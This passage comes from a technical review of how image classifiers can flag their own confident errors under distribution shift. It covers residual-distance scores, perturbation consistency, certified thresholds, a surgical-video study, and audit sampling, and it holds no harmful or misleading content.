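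Evidence retrieval makes at least 11% fewer confident errors in every row, and about a third fewer with 100 classes. This is better than dual calibration, whose improvement mostly disappeared at equal coverage. The result may still slightly overstate the benefit, since the study describes no separate images for choosing the belief threshold.

The bigger gap in the evidence is that every test image came from the same pool as the training images. One of the study's examples suggests what could go wrong when the images change. The network labelled a lion "fox", and the method accepted the label because the three nearest images were all foxes. If a new subtype resembled the wrong category, its nearest images would support the wrong label in the same way.

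### Adding a distance to confidence

CANARY, the method that Shin and Kim propose, has had far more testing on shifted images. It starts from the fact that confidence is a single number. In ViT-B/16, a small change in the 768 features can leave confidence unchanged in all but one direction. CANARY looks for signs of error in what confidence ignores:

1. Take the training images that the network labels correctly, find the 512 directions in which their features vary most, and remove them. What remains of each image's features is its residual.
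2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
3. Turn this distance and the confidence into two scores from 0 to 1, by comparing them with those of correctly labelled validation images. A low score means that few correct predictions look as unusual.
4. Combine the two scores:

S = w ln(confidence score) + (1 − w) ln(residual score)

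The weight w comes from ordinary validation images. In the main tests it ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so confidence always counted for more than the residual score. With w at 0.9, if an image has a confidence score of 0.5 and its residual score falls from 0.5 to 0.01, it drops as far in the ranking as it would if its confidence score had fallen to 0.32 instead.

Shin and Kim compared CANARY with plain softmax confidence on 77 shifted test sets for each of five networks, a total of 385 comparisons. CANARY ranked errors as well as or better than softmax confidence in 382 of them, and only very slightly worse in the other three. No other method they tested was as reliable. Some distance scores, used on their own, ranked ViT-B/16's errors no better than chance.

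The count is less impressive than it sounds because 375 of the 385 comparisons use artificial corruptions of ImageNet, and many of the improvements are very small. The table shows averages over the 77 sets for three of the networks. The last column is the area under the FC% curve, which is FC% averaged over all coverages.

| Network | Error ranking, confidence → CANARY | Average FC%, confidence → CANARY |
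|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.37% → 85.45% | 9.82% → 9.80% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.31% → 85.76% | 9.61% → 9.51% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.18% → 84.06% | 15.53% → 15.33% |

For ViT-B/16, that is about 2 fewer confident errors in 10,000 images, and for EfficientNet-B4 about 20 fewer. The gains were largest on natural changes, such as those in ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and on networks whose confidence ranked errors poorly to begin with, so an operator can estimate the benefit from ordinary validation images before installing CANARY. CANARY takes around 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, so even a small gain may be worth having.

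It can't catch an image that looks typical of the wrong class, because its residual contains nothing unusual. Shin and Kim acknowledge this limit. It matters a lot here because new subtypes often cause this kind of error, and Shin and Kim's tests included neither withheld subtypes nor new scanners.

*ShiftGuard* tested a simpler distance, measured from an image's features to the centre of its predicted class, and combined it with confidence and entropy by logistic regression. Adding the distance worsened error ranking from 92.4% to 88.1% and raised the number of errors among the 5,000 most trusted labels from 8 to 34.

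The two results are compatible. The *ShiftGuard* distance uses all the features, including those that separate the classes and that confidence already reflects, whereas CANARY removes most of that information first. The regression's training data also included only 76 errors. *ShiftGuard* used one training run on CIFAR-10 and tested only clean images, so its result is a reason to check signals before adding them, but not evidence of whether they help or hurt when the images change.

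### Checking whether the label survives small changes

A label seems less trustworthy if it changes when someone rotates the picture by two degrees. Kalita and Singh tested this idea with six mild changes: rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. They scored each prediction by how often its label stayed the same and how little its confidence changed.

On clean images, this consistency score was worse than plain confidence in every family of networks. For the convolutional networks, error ranking was 81.9% with consistency and 87.6% with confidence, and consistency took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

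Checking whether a small change to the image flips the label adds little to confidence scores. Suppose the change moves the chosen label's logit by a and a rival's by b. The rival can overtake only if |a| + |b| is at least as large as the gap between the two highest logits, and |a| + |b| is at most √2 times the overall movement of the logits. A flip therefore requires a small gap or a large movement. Confidence already reflects the gap, so the test helps only if the logits move more for wrong labels than for right ones with the same gap. Among images with similar gaps, the logits moved less for the right label than for the wrong one only 51.5% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

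CIFAR-10 images with added noise were an exception. On these, consistency ranked errors 5 to 11 points better than the logit gap did, and blurring alone was especially informative. Blur removes part of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. To combine consistency with confidence, an operator has to learn how much weight to give each. The gain was 6.7 points when Kalita and Singh learned the weights from labelled examples of other kinds of noise, but 0.9 when they used clean images and 0.2 when they used other kinds of corruption. The method therefore helps mainly when the operator already has labelled examples of a similar problem.

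Averaging a network's confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each picture worked better than checking for agreement. It raised the error-ranking score from 92.0% to 93.9% for 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, but made no difference for another group of 13 networks.

Labels can also be stable and wrong. On retinal scans, a ResNet-18 was right 63% of the time but kept 91% of its labels under the small changes. Part of the cause was that drusen, which are deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training scans but 25% of the test scans, and the network rarely predicted them.

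An operator who knows the new mix of classes can correct for it by multiplying each probability by the class's new share divided by its old share, then rescaling. For example, a model might give a scan a probability of 0.7 for "normal" and 0.3 for "drusen". The normal class's share fell from 47.2% to 25%, so the products are 0.37 for normal and 0.94 for drusen, and the rescaled probability of drusen is 0.72. Across all the retinal models, this correction raised the share of drusen scans labelled correctly from 14% to 53%. Changing a threshold cannot correct wrong labels in this way. Kalita and Singh also estimated the new mix from unlabelled scans, which narrowed the gap between stability and accuracy by 4 points, compared with 10 using the true mix.

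### How calibration data certify an error limit

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee on the accepted error rate comes from labelled images kept out of training. *ShiftGuard* follows the same idea in four steps:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration label.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted calibration images, m, and the wrong labels among them, k.
3. Compute U, the upper end of the exact binomial interval for the accepted error rate, with a small probability δ′ in place of the usual 0.025.
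4. Among the thresholds with U below the target, choose the one that accepts the most images.

The more thresholds are tried, the more likely one is to give a low count by luck, so δ′ has to be smaller. *ShiftGuard* compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. To make all the limits hold together with 95% probability, it set δ′ to 0.05 / 315, or about 0.00016.

With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 5%, the chosen entropy threshold accepted 846 labels, of which 15 were wrong, an observed error rate of 1.8%. U was 4.03%. For that threshold alone, with δ′ at 0.05, U would have been about 2.7%. On 10,000 test images from the same source, the threshold accepted 85% of the labels, and 2.05% of those were wrong.

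With a smaller calibration set, the same procedure accepts fewer images. It accepted 71% of the test images with 250 calibration images and 81% with 500. The number of accepted calibration images also has a minimum, for the same reason as in the rule of three. Even with no errors among them, certifying a 5% limit takes 59 when δ′ is 0.05 and 171 at the stricter level.

### Why the guarantee lapses under a shift

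The limit U cannot be used to detect a change in the source of the images, because it depends only on m and k, both counted on old images. When a new camera arrives, U is still 4.03% even if the true accepted error rate has risen to 15%.

A guarantee on the share of accepted labels that are wrong can fail when only the mix of cases changes. For example, a rule might accept the label "healthy" for half of the healthy patients and a tenth of the sick ones. If half of all patients are sick, 17% of the accepted labels are wrong. If 80% are sick, 44% are wrong, even though the rule still accepts the same share of each group. A guarantee on the share of sick patients whom the rule accepts as healthy would still hold after this change, but not if a new scanner made sick patients look healthier.

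Kalita and Singh devised a guarantee that needs no labels, but it covers whether a prediction is stable, not whether it is correct. They measured how far the six small changes move the logits of unlabelled calibration images, then certified a new image only if its logit gap was too wide for nearly all such movements to close. At a 5% setting, this certified 23% of familiar images, and 98.9% of those had the right label. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it certified fewer than 1%. Certifying so few is safe, but it doesn't help an operator who still has to label the images. The stable errors on retinal scans also show that a prediction can stay the same under small changes and still be wrong.

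### A guarantee tested on surgery videos

Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, tested a certified threshold in a setting where a confident error could contribute to an injury. Guidelines for gallbladder removal call for a clear view of the structures the surgeon is about to clip and cut. The tested system uses an image network to score each second of video, then either confirms that the surgeon has this view or prompts the surgeon to check. Three experts judged every video and decided by majority whether the view was sufficient.

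The standard way to choose the threshold limits false confirmations to an average of 10% of the insufficient videos, but the rate can be higher among harder videos. In the test set, the standard threshold falsely confirmed 8 of the 39 insufficient videos (21%) in which one of the three experts had thought the view sufficient.

A more accurate network can falsely confirm more of the disputed videos if the operator sets the threshold by the overall false-confirmation rate. Disputed videos made up 27% of the insufficient ones in the training data. If the network falsely confirms 6% of the clear cases, an overall rate of 10% allows it to confirm 21% of the disputed ones. If it improves to 3% on the clear cases and the operator loosens the threshold to keep the overall rate at 10%, the rate for disputed videos rises to 29%. Xiang and colleagues prove that, under an idealised model of how experts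 vote, the most sensitive rule at a fixed average false-confirmation rate also confirms the largest share of disputed videos.

Their remedy is to certify several limits at once. They used 700 calibration videos to choose the loosest threshold for which the data supported a 10% limit in every group. The groups included all insufficient videos, the disputed ones, and those from each equipment vendor and group of countries. Another limit covered confirmations that came before the view was clear. The procedure aims for all the limits to hold at once with 90% probability. The operator doesn't need to know whether a new video is disputed, because that information is used only during calibration.

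The team fixed the whole protocol before they downloaded the test labels, then ran it once on 300 videos.

| | Standard threshold | Certified threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed videos falsely confirmed | 8 of 39 | 2 of 39 |
| False confirmations per 100 videos | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| All confirmations per 100 videos | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| Share of confirmations that were false | 46% | 46% |
| Sufficient videos confirmed in time | 35% | 10% |

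FC%, the second row, and the number of confirmations both fell by 72%, so a surgeon who sees a confirmation has no more reason to trust it than before. The guarantee limits how many insufficient videos the system confirms, but a large share of the confirmations can still be wrong when most videos are insufficient, as 79% of the test videos were. The second 46% is also very imprecise because it comes from about 7 false confirmations out of 15. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 73%.

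The test doesn't prove that the limit held, either. Two false confirmations among 39 disputed videos are consistent with a true rate of up to 15%, above the promised 10%. The test videos also differed from the calibration videos, as 21% of them had sufficient views, compared with 29% of the calibration videos. Xiang and colleagues accept that no formal guarantee covers their system exactly as they ran it, and they present the test as evidence instead. They don't claim that the system is ready for use, and it clearly isn't, because its check confirms only one in ten sufficient videos.

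### Auditing the accepted labels

Reviewers see only uncertain images, so their corrections never reveal confident errors, though a rise in corrections can hint that there are some. In the brain-scan study, 9 of 21 flagged scans had wrong labels in the original collection, compared with 20 of 25 with the new camera. Reviewers who tallied their corrections might have noticed the increase, but they could not have used the tally to work out how many more errors had gone unflagged.

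To count those, someone has to label a random sample of accepted images without seeing the classifier's answers. Suppose the true accepted error rate is 5% and the hospital audits 300 accepted labels. The expected number of errors is 300 × 0.05 = 15, with a standard deviation of

√(300 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.8

About 95% of such audits would find between 8 and 22 errors. A hospital that finds exactly 15 can conclude that the true rate is probably between 2.8% and 8.1%. Estimating the rate to within about one percentage point would take roughly 1,800 images.

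An audit of 300 images is good at detecting large changes. Suppose the hospital expects an error rate of 5% and investigates whenever it finds 23 errors or more. If the rate is still 5%, it will investigate needlessly about 3% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 10%, it will investigate about 93% of the time. A rise to 7% would trigger an investigation only about 36% of the time, so the hospital should also add up results over several months. Rare errors need larger samples from the start, because at a true rate of 0.5%, more than a fifth of audits this size would find no errors.

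The hospital can find more errors per hour by auditing a larger share of the most suspicious accepted labels, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates the error rate. Suppose it has accepted 9,000 labels, 1,000 of them only just above the threshold. It audits 150 of these and finds 30 errors, then audits 150 of the other 8,000 and finds 3. Applying each group's error rate to the whole group gives an estimated 200 and 160 errors, so about 4% of all accepted labels are wrong. Without the correction, the estimate would be 11%, from 33 errors in 300 audited labels.

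A new camera or clinic needs its own audit from the first day, because a hospital-wide sample may contain only a few of its images.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Audits take up experts' time, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled images. The simplest method uses the classifier's average confidence as the estimate. Another measures how far average confidence has fallen since validation and, in its basic form, subtracts that drop from the validation accuracy.

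A third method, average thresholded confidence, estimates the error rate on new images using a confidence cut-off chosen on the validation images. If the classifier mislabels 8% of the validation images, the cut-off is set so that 8% of them have confidence below it. If 14% of the new images fall below that cut-off, the estimated error rate is 14%.

Methods that use confidence to estimate accuracy can work when images are corrupted. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Kalita and Singh found that estimates from average thresholded confidence were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 9.1 for plain average confidence. They also built a simple alarm for shifted images, setting its threshold on some corruptions and testing it on others. Using confidence, the alarm reached a balanced accuracy of 94%, where guessing would give 50%.

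Accuracy on new subtypes is harder to estimate from confidence, because confidence falls much less than accuracy does. For ResNet-50 on the 25 ImageNet categories in Su and colleagues' study, accuracy on unseen subtypes was 61%. Average confidence gives an estimate of 82%, and subtracting the fall in confidence from the accuracy on seen subtypes gives 80%.

The same idea extends to the confusion matrix, which counts how often each true class gets each label. If the classifier labels an X-ray "normal" with probabilities of 0.97 for "normal" and 0.03 for "COVID-19", the method adds 0.97 to the count of healthy patients labelled "normal" and 0.03 to the count of missed COVID-19 patients. A thousand such X-rays give an estimate of 30 missed patients, even if the classifier actually missed 200. Because the method relies on the classifier's own probabilities, it fails when the classifier is falsely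 certain, and those are the cases an operator most needs to find.

Estimates can avoid the classifier's confidence and still go wrong. One uses only the labels, and assumes that the mix of patients has changed while the classifier's error rates for each class have not. Suppose validation showed that the classifier gives the label "diseased" to 90% of diseased patients and 5% of healthy ones. If it now gives that label to 16% of all patients, the diseased share π must satisfy

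0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.16

so π is about 13%. The classifier would then be missing a tenth of these patients, or 1.3% of everyone it sees.

But a new scanner that makes diseased patients look healthier could produce the same 16%. If 20% of patients are diseased and the classifier now catches only 60% of them, it correctly labels 12% of all patients "diseased" and wrongly labels another 4%. The diseased patients it misses make up 8% of all patients, six times the estimate. The hospital can't tell from the unlabelled images which explanation is right, but it can find out with a random audit. Among 300 "normal" labels, it would expect to find about 5 missed patients if only the mix had changed, and about 29 if the scanner had caused the problem.
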